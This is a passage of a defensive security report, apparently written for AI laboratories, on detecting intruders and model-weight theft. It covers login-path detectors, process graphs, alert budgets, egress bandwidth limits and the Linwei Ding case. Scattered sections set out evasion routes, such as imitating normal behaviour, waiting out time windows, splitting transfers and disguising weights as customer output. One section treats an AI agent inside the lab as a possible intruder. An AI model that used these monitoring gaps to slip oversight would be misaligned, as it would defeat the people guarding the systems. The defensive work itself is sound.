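Hopper detected 309 of 327 attacks, with about nine false alarms a day. Siadati and Memon's detector, which scores single logins, would have raised nearly eight times as many false alarms to catch the same number. But 326 of the attacks were simulations, and the simulated intruders generally moved in the way Hopper was designed to detect. The remaining attack was an exercise by Dropbox's own testers, and Hopper ranked it as the most suspicious path of the day. Dropbox knew of no real lateral movement in its network.

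An AI laboratory would have to adapt Hopper. Ho and colleagues warn that it may fail where many people have broad privileges, because an intruder may not need a second account. Hopper also accepts the account name on any login from a gateway, since Dropbox's gateways required strong proof of identity. In a laboratory where everyone enters the cluster through a gateway, this rule would exclude most of the traffic from detection, so the software should trace each session back to the device that started it.

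Almost half of Hopper's false alarms about ambiguous paths arose because it incorrectly inferred which login had led to the next. Recording the session and run numbers recommended earlier would remove much of this guesswork.

### Graphs of process activity

Some detectors follow activity inside a machine in a similar way, by building a provenance graph. Each process, file and network connection is a point in the graph, and each interaction is a line between two points. If Python reads a weight file and writes an archive, and `curl` then sends the archive to an outside address, the graph connects these events. Bilot and Pasquier (2025) explain in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* that many such detectors learn what normal graphs look like and flag unusual activity.

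Several research groups reported nearly perfect results with this method. However, after re-implementing eight leading detectors in one framework, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) identified nine shortcomings and concluded in *Sometimes Simpler is Better* that the detectors were not ready for practical use. Velox, a much simpler model they introduced, was competitive with the complicated ones.

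Moon and colleagues examined nine published detectors and traced some of the high scores to the scoring method. One detector, ThreaTrace, appeared to have a precision of 94%, but only seven of its 994 alarms, fewer than 1%, were for items that its own answer key listed as part of the attack. The scoring method also counted listed items within two steps of an alarm as detections, and ignored false alarms within two steps of a listed item.

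Four of the programs also used the test labels to choose which version of the detector, or which threshold, to report. When Moon and colleagues removed this advantage from four configurations of two detectors, the scores fell by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the ranking stayed the same.

A programming error gave Velox information about how many connections each item had, which its designers hadn't intended. Its scores fell when Moon and colleagues corrected the error and gave it only the type of each item. Simple models may still be competitive, but the original comparison doesn't show that they can perform well with so little information.

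Even a correct alarm may not help an analyst much. *ORTHRUS* (2025) criticises earlier detectors for producing a lot of output unrelated to the attack, and proposes a detector that reconstructs the attacker's path. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, found that several detectors noticed attacks but gave too little information about the processes involved for an investigation. Their own more complex model was clearly better on only one of their main datasets, the one with the most informative records. A laboratory should therefore try a simple detector on its own data first, and check a sample of the alarms before trusting the detector's score.

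### Intruders who imitate normal behaviour

If an intruder uses an administrator's usual machines at the usual hours, each event gets a low rarity score. Ho and colleagues simulated 41 such attacks, in which the intruder used only connections that employees had made before and credentials that their owners had recently used on the same machine. Their detector, Hopper, caught 38, because even familiar connections can form an unusual path when one person follows them in sequence.

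Imitating normal behaviour also limits where an intruder can go. For 37 of the 50 employees whose machines served as starting points, the simulation found no inconspicuous route to a high-value server. An organisation that gives people access only to what they need will have fewer such routes.

Hopper missed nine attacks that followed familiar connections and another nine because of errors in the login records. Allowing 11 alerts a day for ambiguous paths, instead of five, would have caught the first nine. An intruder could also evade Hopper by waiting more than 24 hours between logins, after which the software no longer connects them. When Ho and colleagues doubled this limit, Hopper still caught 90% of the attacks with about as many false alarms, so a laboratory could use a longer limit.

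Other intruders might disguise their commands. Shoeb and colleagues altered 250 commands with methods such as encoding them or splitting up words. BERT classified 72% of them correctly and SENTINEL 91%, mainly because SENTINEL's character-level part can detect patterns that remain when the words change.

An intruder could also produce many odd but harmless events to distract analysts, or try to influence what a detector learns. Ongun and colleagues reply that the odd events would still lead analysts to the right machine. They also consider it infeasible to corrupt enough of their training data, which comes from millions of computers. The second argument doesn't apply to a baseline built from one engineer's activity, because a single intruder may have produced much of the recent history.

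An intruder can imitate normal behaviour perfectly if the stolen account already has access to everything they want. If a researcher copies weight files every day, an intruder using that researcher's account can copy one more, and a baseline of hosts or commands will show little difference. The laboratory then has to rely on details that are harder to imitate, such as the device, the file's destination and whether the copy is part of an assigned task.

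### The noisy baseline of AI research

None of these studies reports separate results for an AI research cluster. *SCADE* (2024) comes closest, proposing a way to find unusual commands on high-performance systems by combining their text with their context. Judging how well the other methods would transfer requires some inference, but some problems are foreseeable.

Working hours are little help in detecting intruders, because training runs fail at night, colleagues work in different time zones and people stay late before deadlines. If an engineer's sessions are spread evenly over the day, every hour has the same surprisal, 4.6 bits, so defenders can't use the hour to distinguish one session from another.

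Researchers may try several new packages in a week, so a detector that flags each first use will mostly report ordinary research. Momeni and colleagues mention that Hydra is both a password-cracking program and a harmless framework for configuring Python software, so a rule that matches only the name would confuse the two. Baselines, like rules, are more useful when they track what a program does rather than which program it is. If 50 colleagues adopt the same package in a week, the peer score will soon fall, but this would also happen if an attacker had tampered with a popular package.

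A researcher who starts one job on 2,000 machines may cause 10,000 process launches within seconds. The baseline should count these launches as one job, or a single decision will outweigh months of ordinary work. The machines in the job make a good peer group because they should all be doing nearly the same thing. A shell that opens on only one of them deserves attention, unless that machine has a special role such as saving the model.

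Agents distort baselines most when they share a person's account. Suppose the engineer with 4,000 sessions starts using agents, which make another 400,000 sessions under her name, spread evenly over the 200 hosts. The host she has never visited herself now scores 7.7 bits and the one she has visited 1,500 times scores 6.9, where before the two scores were more than ten bits apart. An intruder using her account by hand could now visit any of these hosts without standing out.

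If people and agents have separate identities, the laboratory can compare each agent run with earlier runs of the same kind of task. An agent that tests models might issue different commands every time but always send its results to the same server. A connection to a second server would then get a high anomaly score, however much other activity surrounded it.

The laboratory also needs to plan for switching its agents to a new model. The behaviour of thousands of runs may change at once, which could trigger so many alerts that analysts would easily miss a real intruder. To prevent this, engineers can run the new model on a standard set of tasks before the switch and build a baseline from the results. They should keep the old baseline while any agents still use the old model.

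Baselines, like program allowlists, are more dependable where work changes slowly. A service account that copies finished models to storage may use the same two machines and the same few calls for months, so even one new source address stands out. A laboratory with no baselines should start with accounts like this one and add the research cluster after it has separated the agents' activity from people's.

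## Comparing rules and baselines, and combining them

A detector that rarely makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms, because intruders cause so few of the events it examines. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Only about 1% of the people who test positive are ill, because there are so many healthy people that the few the test gets wrong far outnumber the sick.

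### The arithmetic of rare intruders

Suppose a laboratory records 10 million administrative events a day, and an intruder causes 50 of them. Detector A, a loose behavioural baseline, flags 80% of the intruder's events and one harmless event in 1,000. Detector B, a narrow rule, flags 40% of the intruder's events and one harmless event in 100,000.

| The system raises an alert when | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
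|---|---|---|---|
| A flags an event | 40 | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| B flags an event | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| Both flag it, and their errors are independent | 16 | 0.1 | 99% |
| Both flag it, and A also flags half of B's false alerts | 16 | 50 | 24% |

If each alert took five minutes to check, A's alerts would take more than 100 analysts working eight hours a day, while B's would take one person about ten hours. B misses most of the intruder's events, but a single alert may start an investigation that finds the rest. B is therefore more useful, unless the intruder does nothing that its rule covers.

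A's false-positive rate would have to fall to one in 250,000, with no loss of recall, for half of its alerts to be correct. Axelsson arrived at a similar requirement for a small network with a million log records and two intrusions a day. At a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, only two thirds of the alarms would be correct, even if the detector caught every intrusion. He expected staff to stop trusting a system if half of its alarms were false, although his evidence came from power stations, paper mills and ships.

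Figures from a working security team are worse than either example. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite a security operations centre (the group that monitors an organisation's alerts) that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them corresponded to real attacks, or about 2 to 13 a day. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes this imbalance as a main cause of alert fatigue.

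### Why two detectors make the same mistakes

In the third row of the table, A's chance of wrongly flagging an event is one in 1,000 even when B has flagged it. In the fourth row, which is probably more realistic, that chance is one in two, so there are 500 times as many false alerts.

A signature rule and a baseline can both work as designed and still produce a false alert. For example, an engineer who has to repair a domain controller at 3 a.m. might copy the account database before she starts. The copy matches the rule, and it departs from her baseline because she has never used that server or that command. In the security operations centre that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite, 49% of alerts correctly matched activity that turned out to have a business reason. Much of that activity was probably also unusual for the person doing it.

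Detectors that use the same records also share any errors in them. If the inventory of company devices lacks a new laptop, a policy rule and a baseline may both treat it as an intruder's. Both can also miss the same intrusion, for instance when a machine stops sending logs. The table's figure of 16 true alerts is based on the assumption that each detector catches intrusions independently of the other. Without that assumption, the number could be anywhere from 10 to 20.

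A laboratory can measure the overlap by taking a month of B's false alerts and counting how many A also flagged. The overlap should be smaller if the detectors monitor different things, such as command text and network traffic destinations, because the engineer's repair would then trigger only one of them.

Requiring both detectors to agree also discards many true alerts. In the example, at least one detector flags 44 of the intruder's events, but both flag only 16. Google's two-stage command detector likewise can't catch a command that its loose rules don't select.

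### Adding up evidence about one account

The alternative is to collect every signal about a person or machine and judge them together. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of each signal. It is the probability of seeing the signal if an intruder controls the account, divided by the probability of seeing it if only the owner does.

Suppose an intruder controls one of a laboratory's 2,000 accounts, so the odds for any given account are about 1 to 2,000. The following rates, for one week, are assumptions:

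- 50% of intruders and 5% of ordinary users log in from a new device, a ratio of 10.
- 60% of intruders and 6% of ordinary users visit a server that is new to them and their colleagues, also a ratio of 10.
- 40% of intruders and 2% of ordinary users read a stored secret for the first time, a ratio of 20.

None of these signals alone raises the probability of an intruder above 1%. If all three appear on one account and are independent, the combined ratio is 10 × 10 × 20 = 2,000, which makes the odds even. The absence of a signal lowers the odds. For example, a week with no new device has a ratio of 0.50/0.95, or 0.53, which roughly halves them.

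A signal that is correlated with an earlier one needs a smaller ratio. By itself, detector A has a ratio of 0.8/0.001, or 800. If A also flags half of B's false alerts, its ratio after B has flagged the event is only 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Repeated signals cause the same problem. An employee who uses a new laptop for five days has produced one piece of evidence, but software that multiplied by a ratio of 10 each day would reach 100,000.

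A laboratory can count how often ordinary users cause each signal, but it will have few real intrusions from which to estimate the other half of the ratio. Simpler weights avoid this problem. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested one such scheme in a simulated company modelled on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. Each signal has a weight w, and each account or machine has a risk r between 0 and 1:

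w = s / (1 + f/10)

new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Here s is the signal's score and f is how many times a day its rule fires across the company. A signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.08 if it fires 90 times. Two signals of weight 0.5 in quick succession raise an account's risk to 0.75, above the alert level of 0.7. Risk halves every six hours, so the same two signals six hours apart would raise the risk to only 0.625.

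With a limit of ten false alarms a day, simply summing the scores found 2% of the attacks, while the weighted formula found 49%. When Canale increased the half-life of risk from one hour to 24 hours, false alarms rose from about 10 a day to 120.

An intruder who waits a week between steps would be harder to detect with a score that covers only a short period. To look for slow intrusions, a laboratory could keep a second score that counts only rare signals over 90 days, and have someone review the highest totals each week.

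Evidence also has to be linked across the identities an intruder uses. If each AI agent run has its own identity, the score for that identity is useless after the run ends unless some of it passes to the person who started the run. Canale's software passes 40% of a signal's weight to linked accounts and machines, except through anything with more than 150 links. At a laboratory, the job scheduler and the login gateway would exceed that cap, and without the cap one odd job could make everyone look suspicious. Removing the links reduced detection of attacks that crossed several systems from 81% to 62%, with the same limit on false alarms, but hardly changed detection of attacks confined to one system.

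### Setting the threshold by the analysts' time

To set an alert budget like Hopper's, a laboratory first works out how many alerts its analysts can read. If three analysts each spend five hours a day on alerts, and each alert takes half an hour, the team can handle 30 a day. It might reserve ten of these for alerts from decoys and policy rules, which always deserve attention, and use the other 20 for the accounts with the highest scores. A reasonable starting threshold for those accounts is the score that accounts exceeded 600 times in the past 30 days, an average of 20 times a day.

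A fixed threshold won't hold the number of alerts steady. Canale set thresholds on three simulated companies and applied them to seven others. The combined detectors averaged about ten false alarms a day, as intended, but each detector exceeded ten at two to four of the seven companies. A team can avoid this by investigating the highest-ranked accounts each day until its time runs out. It should also record the score of the first account it skipped. If that score rises over time, the team needs more analysts or better detectors.

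With a fixed limit on false alarms, detectors find a smaller share of attacks as activity grows. When Canale multiplied the simulated company's staff and traffic by ten, the share that one combined detector found within ten false alarms a day fell from 62% to 32%. Agents that multiply a laboratory's activity would probably make detection harder too, even if the laboratory doesn't hire anyone.

### Rules and baselines on the same attacks

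Canale's study is also a rare direct comparison of the two methods. The simulated company had 200 employees and about 415,000 events a day, and faced 26 types of attack, including theft of model weights. "Tuned" rules have exceptions for harmless activity that triggered the rules during a 12-hour trial.

| Method | Attacks found at its own threshold | False alarms a day at that threshold | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
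|---|---|---|---|
| Signature rules | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Behavioural baselines | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Tuned rules | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Tuned rules and baselines, added up per account or machine | 63% | 11 | 63% |
| The same, with risk passed along links | 71% | 19 | 71% |

Neither basic signatures nor baselines were much use alone to a team that could tolerate only ten false alarms a day. Tuning made the signatures useful, and combining them with baselines found another 11% of the attacks. No method within that limit detected thefts by bulk copying that appeared in only one system's log until Canale added baselines for how much each account normally reads from each table at each hour. These found 29 of 39 such attacks without adding false alarms, though he wrote them after noticing that the other methods missed these attacks.

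The combination detected unfamiliar attacks only slightly better than rules did. Ten of the attack types were written after the rules had been tuned. Tuned rules found 85% of the earlier types but 22% of the new ones, while the best combination found 97% and 30%. All these figures come from one researcher's simulation, which had unusually complete records and about 35 attacks a day, so the ranking of the methods is more credible than the percentages.

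Baselines have performed poorly on real records. In *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, a study for France's national cybersecurity agency, Larroche (2026) retested three detectors that learn which machines normally connect to each other. The logs came from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where testers had simulated an intrusion. Of about 370 million logins, 702 were labelled malicious.

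The best detector, Argus, scored a malicious login higher than a harmless one about 98% of the time. But its precision, averaged over all levels of recall, was only 0.09%. That is about 470 times better than guessing, but on average fewer than one alert in 1,000 was correct. Argus's designers had reported 32%, partly because their evaluation left out every login that used a different authentication protocol from the malicious ones.

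Larroche points out that a detector may need to catch only a few of an intruder's logins, and that the labels cover only part of what the testers did, so the figure may make detection look somewhat worse than it is. However, Canale ran his own detectors on the same logs and found the testers' activity only once, even with 100 false alarms a day. His combined detectors had far less information there, because the logs came from a single source with no tables linking people to devices.

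The table below compares the methods on the problems a laboratory is likely to face. It covers policy rules and decoys, which Canale's signature rules did not include.

| Problem | Rules | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Known technique | Reliable if the rule matches an outcome, fragile if it matches wording | Detect it only when it is unusual for the account |
| New technique | Miss it unless the intruder takes a forbidden route or uses a decoy | Can detect it, along with many harmless novelties |
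| Stolen account | Detect a wrong device or a missing ticket | Detect a change of habits, but little if the intruder needs only the owner's usual access |
| Insider acting within their role | Miss it until the insider moves data somewhere forbidden | Usually miss it, though an unusual volume may stand out |
| Slow intruder | Work well on single events, but sequence rules run out of time | Short memories lose the evidence, and long ones may treat the intruder as normal |
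| AI agent | Work well on credentials and destinations, badly on commands | Need a separate identity for each run and many similar tasks |
| Explanation offered to the analyst | Name the suspected misuse | Show what was rare, without saying why it matters |
| Upkeep | People write rules and review exceptions | Software relearns, but people must check what it has learned |

Rules are riskier to maintain when few of them cover a given technique. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that 84 of the 329 attack techniques covered by the public Sigma collection each depended on a single rule. Exceptions lasted as long in those rules as in others, so maintainers apparently didn't prioritize reviewing them.

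### Where each method notices the four intruders

The criminal with a stolen login would trigger a policy rule when first logging in from a device the company didn't issue. If the criminal instead persuades an employee to share control of a company laptop, that rule won't trigger, and the first alert will come when an unapproved program such as WinSCP starts. A signature rule might never trigger, because WinSCP is a legitimate program. A baseline would give the unfamiliar device a high score, but employees replace laptops too, so the account might not reach the alert threshold until it began uploading files to a new destination.

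The state team may trigger no alerts for months if it uses an administrator's own workstation during approved sessions. The first rule-based alert would come from a service account used on the wrong machine, or from an attempt to enter a server that the ticket didn't cover. A baseline might trigger an alert earlier, when the team used the administrator's account to read secrets from a cluster that account had never managed. If the team waits weeks between steps, only a long-term score will connect them. If the team was already inside when the laboratory built the baseline, the baseline may never trigger an alert.

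A malicious employee is the hardest to catch with either method. Reading a colleague's project breaks a rule only if the laboratory compartmentalizes its information. Otherwise, the first rule the employee breaks is probably one against copying data to an unapproved place. A baseline may reveal interest in unrelated material sooner, but this signal is weak because many researchers are curious about work outside their own. Neither method will detect an employee who photographs files they open every day.

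**The AI agent inside the laboratory** would trigger a policy rule as soon as it used a credential that nobody had issued for its run. It would deviate from its baseline if it contacted a system that earlier runs of the same task had never used. Both methods require the agent to have an identity separate from its owner's. If it works with its owner's keys, the rule can't detect that an agent is using a credential meant for a person, and earlier agent activity may already have distorted the owner's baseline.

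### The case for starting with each method

One argument for rules is their precision. Axelsson reviewed the few tests available in 2000 and found that baselines had false-alarm rates ten to 1,000 times higher than his standard allowed, while some signature detectors came close to meeting it. He had good data on only one kind of baseline, but Larroche's results suggest that the problem has persisted. Stamp's trial on live commands supports the same conclusion, and Elastic responded to the Hugging Face intrusion with a list of rules.

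CISA makes the strongest official case for behaviour-based detection. Its prioritised advice for detecting intruders who live off the land puts logging first, then baselines, then software that compares all current activity with those baselines. It also recommends user and entity behaviour analytics, products that combine signals about each person or machine from several sources. For privileged accounts, it says baselines should cover which tools administrators use and in what order.

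CISA reasons that only context can distinguish an intruder from an administrator who uses the same tools. Larroche similarly argues that defenders would need many rules to cover all the tools used for lateral movement, and that some would constantly flag ordinary remote management. Axelsson left open whether anyone could detect stolen identities or new attacks without looking for unusual behaviour.

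Supporters of rules and supporters of baselines disagree less than they seem to. CISA recommends both policy rules and baselines, and says that its measures work best together. Researchers proposed combining the two methods as early as 1988.

A laboratory starting from nothing would probably do better to set up policy rules and decoys first, because each alert they raise is worth investigating on its own. It can then add baselines for service accounts whose activity is regular, followed by a combined score for people and agents. This order depends on how much of the route to the weights the laboratory can restrict. On a research cluster where almost everyone can access almost everything, few routes are forbidden, so few rules can be written. Baselines are needed most on such a cluster, but they also raise the most false alarms there, so reducing access may improve detection more than a better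 model would.

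## Watching weights, code and research documents as they are copied

An intruder who imitates an administrator well can avoid unusual commands, machines and hours. But to steal a model's weights, they still have to move a very large file out of the laboratory, whichever account or tool they use. The copying may therefore be the best point at which to detect someone who uses only legitimate commands. Detection at this point is late, however, because the intruder can already read the weights and defenders have only until the transfer finishes to stop it.

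### Who normally reads a weight file

During training, the machines regularly save a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model that lets the job resume after a failure. A checkpoint is often several times larger than the finished weights because it also holds numbers needed to continue training. Engineers later convert the last checkpoint into a smaller file and load it onto inference servers, which run the model to answer requests.

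The table follows the weights through a typical laboratory. Arrangements differ, so a security team should draw up its own version.

| Where the weights are | Who normally reads them | Record that shows a read | Reads that deserve an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | The training job when it restarts, and jobs that test the model's progress | Storage access log, matched with the scheduler's records | A person reads one directly, or a job from another project does |
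| Finished weights in storage | Conversion, testing and fine-tuning jobs, and a few researchers | Storage access log, with the job number and bytes read | No approved job or ticket explains the read |
| Inference servers | The program that runs the model, when a server starts | Storage access log for the download, and the server's own audit log for later reads | Any other program opens the local copy |
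| Backups | The backup service, and engineers who test that they can restore a file | Backup log and control-plane log | Someone restores the file to an unfamiliar machine |
| Researchers' working copies | The researcher who made the copy, and their jobs | Audit log on that machine | Another account opens the copy, or it outlasts the experiment |

The total volume of reads is a poor indicator of theft. If 500 inference servers each load a 2 TB model on release day, they read 1,000 TB, and a thief's copy adds 0.2%. It is better to check that every read has a legitimate reason. The deployment system has a list of the 500 servers that should load the model, so a read by any other machine stands out immediately. Some servers fetch the file from a neighbour or a cache instead of central storage, so the team has to collect records of those reads too.

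Storage systems also let a program read a file in pieces. A rule that counts complete downloads would miss a thief who reads a hundredth of the file each day, so the software should add up the bytes each person or job has read over several months.

Central storage logs have two gaps. First, they don't show what happens after a file reaches a server's own disk, where an intruder with administrator rights can open it again. The Linux audit service can record every program that opens files in a chosen folder, but it doesn't record an intruder reading the weights from the server's memory. The second gap is copying between cloud customers' accounts, which can happen inside the provider's network without crossing the laboratory's boundary. The laboratory should forbid sharing with outside accounts and raise an alert when anyone changes that setting.

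### How long the theft takes

The time needed to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. The last column shows the same model after a thief has reduced each parameter from 16 bits to 4.

| Outbound speed | 2 TB | 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
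| 100 Mbit/s | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 19 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days |

At 1 Gbit/s, an intruder could start copying after the security team goes home and finish before it returns. At 1 Mbit/s, the full copy takes longer than the median of 122 days that Mandiant reports for detecting espionage, but the reduced copy takes less. The laboratory would have to lower the limit to about 0.38 Mbit/s to make the reduced copy take 122 days, and half of the intrusions would still last longer because 122 days is a median.

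A slow transfer gives defenders more chances to notice it. Suppose they have a 2% chance of noticing it each day. A thief who needs only one day will succeed 98% of the time, one who needs 46 days about 39% of the time, and one who needs 185 days about 2% of the time. This calculation assumes that each day's chance is independent, which is optimistic, because monitoring software that ignores a certain destination on the first day will probably ignore it on the last day too.

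### Compression, partial copies and many channels

Ordinary compression, such as zipping, usually shrinks a model's weights much less than storing them at lower precision does, because the numbers contain little repetition. A laboratory should plan for the smallest version that a thief would still find useful, which may be a quarter of the official size or less.

Part of a large model is rarely useful without the rest, but an intruder can copy the whole model in small parts. At 10 GB a day, copying a 2 TB model takes 200 days, and an alert for anyone who sends more than 20 GB in a day would never fire. The team therefore needs running totals, kept for at least a year, of the data each account sends and each destination receives. If a laboratory fine-tunes a model that anyone can download, the changes may fit in a file of a few gigabytes or less, and limits on outbound data won't protect it.

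An intruder can also divide the copy among many machines. If a laboratory allows each machine 1 Mbit/s and the intruder controls 200 of them, the combined speed is 200 Mbit/s and the full copy takes 22 hours. The limit therefore has to apply to the total traffic leaving the protected network through every route.

Answers to customers are the hardest route to limit. A service that produces a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out 32 Mbit/s of text. An intruder who disguised the weights as answers and took over all of that capacity could send 2 TB in under six days. Customers would complain long before then, but an intruder who used a twentieth of the capacity would need only about four months. The laboratory can compare the bytes sent with the tokens billed, since disguised data would have no matching charge unless the intruder also controlled a paying account.

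Limits on outbound traffic slow legitimate work too. A researcher sending a partner a 100 GB dataset at 1 Mbit/s would wait more than nine days. Downloads also slow down, because the receiving machine continually sends small confirmations. Tight limits are therefore practical only around the systems that hold weights. Large transfers from those systems can use a separate route, which opens for a few hours after two people approve the file and its destination.

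None of this affects someone who carries the weights out by hand. A 2 TB disk fits in a pocket, so the laboratory also has to control which machines accept removable disks.

### What Anthropic says it runs

Anthropic introduced limits on outbound bandwidth, which it calls egress bandwidth controls, with its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the controls use the size of the weights to the defender's advantage, because security systems can block traffic that looks unusually heavy. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of the company's systems. This implies that the limits in force that May were not yet that low.

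Anthropic also reported that setting the limits improved detection and response, because its staff had to find out how data was leaving the company's internal systems. Any laboratory would probably benefit in the same way. An engineer who wants to cap traffic at 10 Mbit/s first has to explain every flow that exceeds the cap, and the resulting list of approved flows can serve as a policy rule.

An intruder who controls the network equipment could raise the bandwidth limit. In its report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic lists bandwidth controls alongside change management, control over which software runs on employees' machines, and two-person authorisation. A laboratory could combine these measures by requiring two people to approve any change to the limit and by alerting the security team whenever it changes. The hardware limits in the draft SL5 standard would be even harder to change.

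### Why code and documents get through

Bandwidth limits do almost nothing to protect research documents. Prosecutors said that the Google engineer Linwei Ding copied about 14,000 pages of research documents. At an assumed 3 kB of text per page, that is 42 MB, which takes less than six minutes to send at 1 Mbit/s. His copies included 4,374 screenshots, according to The Wire China, a business magazine that covered his trial. At an assumed 1 MB each, the screenshots would take less than ten hours to send at that rate, while the 2 TB model would take half a year.

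Source code is just as small. A million lines of 40 characters also take up about 40 MB. Developers routinely start by copying entire repositories to their machines, and a coding agent may do so at the start of every run. Defenders can still use the repository's log to find an account that copies projects its owner doesn't work on, especially if the laboratory divides its research into compartments.

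Companies try to protect such material with data-loss monitoring software, which examines files as people upload them, email them or save them to a removable disk. It can look for labels such as "confidential", passages that match known documents, or details attached to the file, such as its author and original folder. It can also check the destination. The first three checks depend on the file still resembling the original. Pasting the text into a new document may remove the label, author and folder, and a screenshot turns the text into a picture that the software may not read.

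### How Linwei Ding copied Google's documents

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) states that his job entitled him to read confidential material about them. The material he took described Google's own AI chips, the machines built around those and other companies' chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom network card. The charges did not involve model weights.

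Ding used only ordinary programs. He copied text and screenshots from internal documents into Apple Notes on his company MacBook, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. According to the indictment, he did this from May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023. He uploaded 129 files on the first day and nearly 600 by July. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents.

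Google had more monitoring than many companies. According to the indictment, it logged certain transfers, recorded uploads to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, and checked that every device was known to the company. Only employees whose work required it, including Ding, had access to these documents. Google also compared where employees badged into buildings with where their network connections came from, and was supposed to receive an alert if the two didn't match.

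Google's security staff explained at the trial why they missed the copying. The Wire China reports that software on company devices recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day. If that rate held all year and each document counted as one event, Ding's uploads were about one in 1.7 million of the year's recorded events. Matt Linton, who helped investigate the case for Google, testified that pasting the text had removed details the monitoring software used, such as the authors' identifiers and the original folder.

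The first alert came in December 2023, seven months after the main series of uploads ended. While in China raising money for his own company, Zhisuan, Ding uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account. Google noticed because some of the files contained information about its employees, and it suspected he might leave and recruit colleagues. On December 8, an investigator questioned him by video. Ding said he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement saying he had deleted all the company's information, and the investigator closed the case without discovering the earlier uploads.

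During the same trip, an intern scanned Ding's badge at Google's office on December 4, 6 and 8, so he appeared to be at work in California. His laptop was connecting from China, and The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the difference. The intern testified that employees often scanned badges for each other after Google began requiring them to return to the office.

Ding resigned on December 26. About three days later, someone outside Google told the company that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. Google suspended his network access, searched his past activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. His laptop still worked the next morning, and its logs recorded him deleting thousands of PDF files before Google locked it. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

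### How the case ended

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says that the stolen secrets filled more than 2,000 pages and that Ding downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned.

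In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He had no such doubts about the thefts, and in June had described "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and his company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

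Ding's lawyers argued he had kept personal notes to remember his own work, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent the alleged secrets to anyone. On September 1, the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the fine at $2,500. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

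### What could have caught him earlier

Google already had records of the uploads, so better rules for using them might have been enough. The simplest rule would depend only on where a file is sent. Few engineers with access to chip designs need to send work files to a personal account, so a laboratory can block such uploads or require a reason. The monitoring software has to record which account receives the file as well as the web address. This was probably especially important at Google, where employees' work files and personal files could both go to Google Drive.

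Counting each employee's uploads to personal accounts would also have helped, because a single PDF means little. Ding's 129 in one day would probably have put him near the top of any list of employees ranked by such uploads. A team that reviewed the top 20 names each month could have asked him about them in June 2022, nearly a year before the copying ended. Some people on that list would be saving payslips and holiday photographs, so the reviewer should start with a polite question.

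The December alert was the best opportunity to discover the copying. An investigator who finds one suspicious upload should search the same person's transfers as far back as the records go before accepting an explanation. At Google, such a search would have revealed more than 1,000 files three weeks before the outside tip arrived.

It would also have needed old records, because Ding's first upload was 19 months old when Google found it. If Google had deleted its upload records after a year, investigators would have had no record of uploads before December 2022, including those of the nearly 600 documents he took in the first three months. Records of files sent out of the company are few compared with records of process launches, so a laboratory can keep them for three years, like its records of reads from weight storage.

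These measures would do less against a more careful employee. Ding could have photographed his screen with his own phone, or remembered what he read. In 2022 a business partner in China asked Ding about confidentiality at Google, and Ding replied that the rules covered documents but not the knowledge a person has after leaving the job.

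## From an alert to a decision

The alert that led Google to question Linwei Ding in December 2023 was correct, but the investigator accepted his explanation and closed the case. Security staff call this first decision triage. An analyst either closes the alert or escalates it to someone who investigates further. When the alert is about a legitimate tool, identifying the program doesn't show whether its use was malicious, so the analyst has to find out whether anyone had a good reason to use it that way.

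### Five questions

| Question | Where to look | Suggests ordinary work | Suggests an intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what acted, and how certain is the identity? | Sign-in log, device inventory, agent-run records | A fresh login from a company laptop | A session that moved to another device, or a service account that someone used by hand |
| Does a ticket, job or colleague explain it? | Access service, job scheduler, on-call rota | A ticket that predates the action and covers it | No explanation, or one that appeared afterwards |
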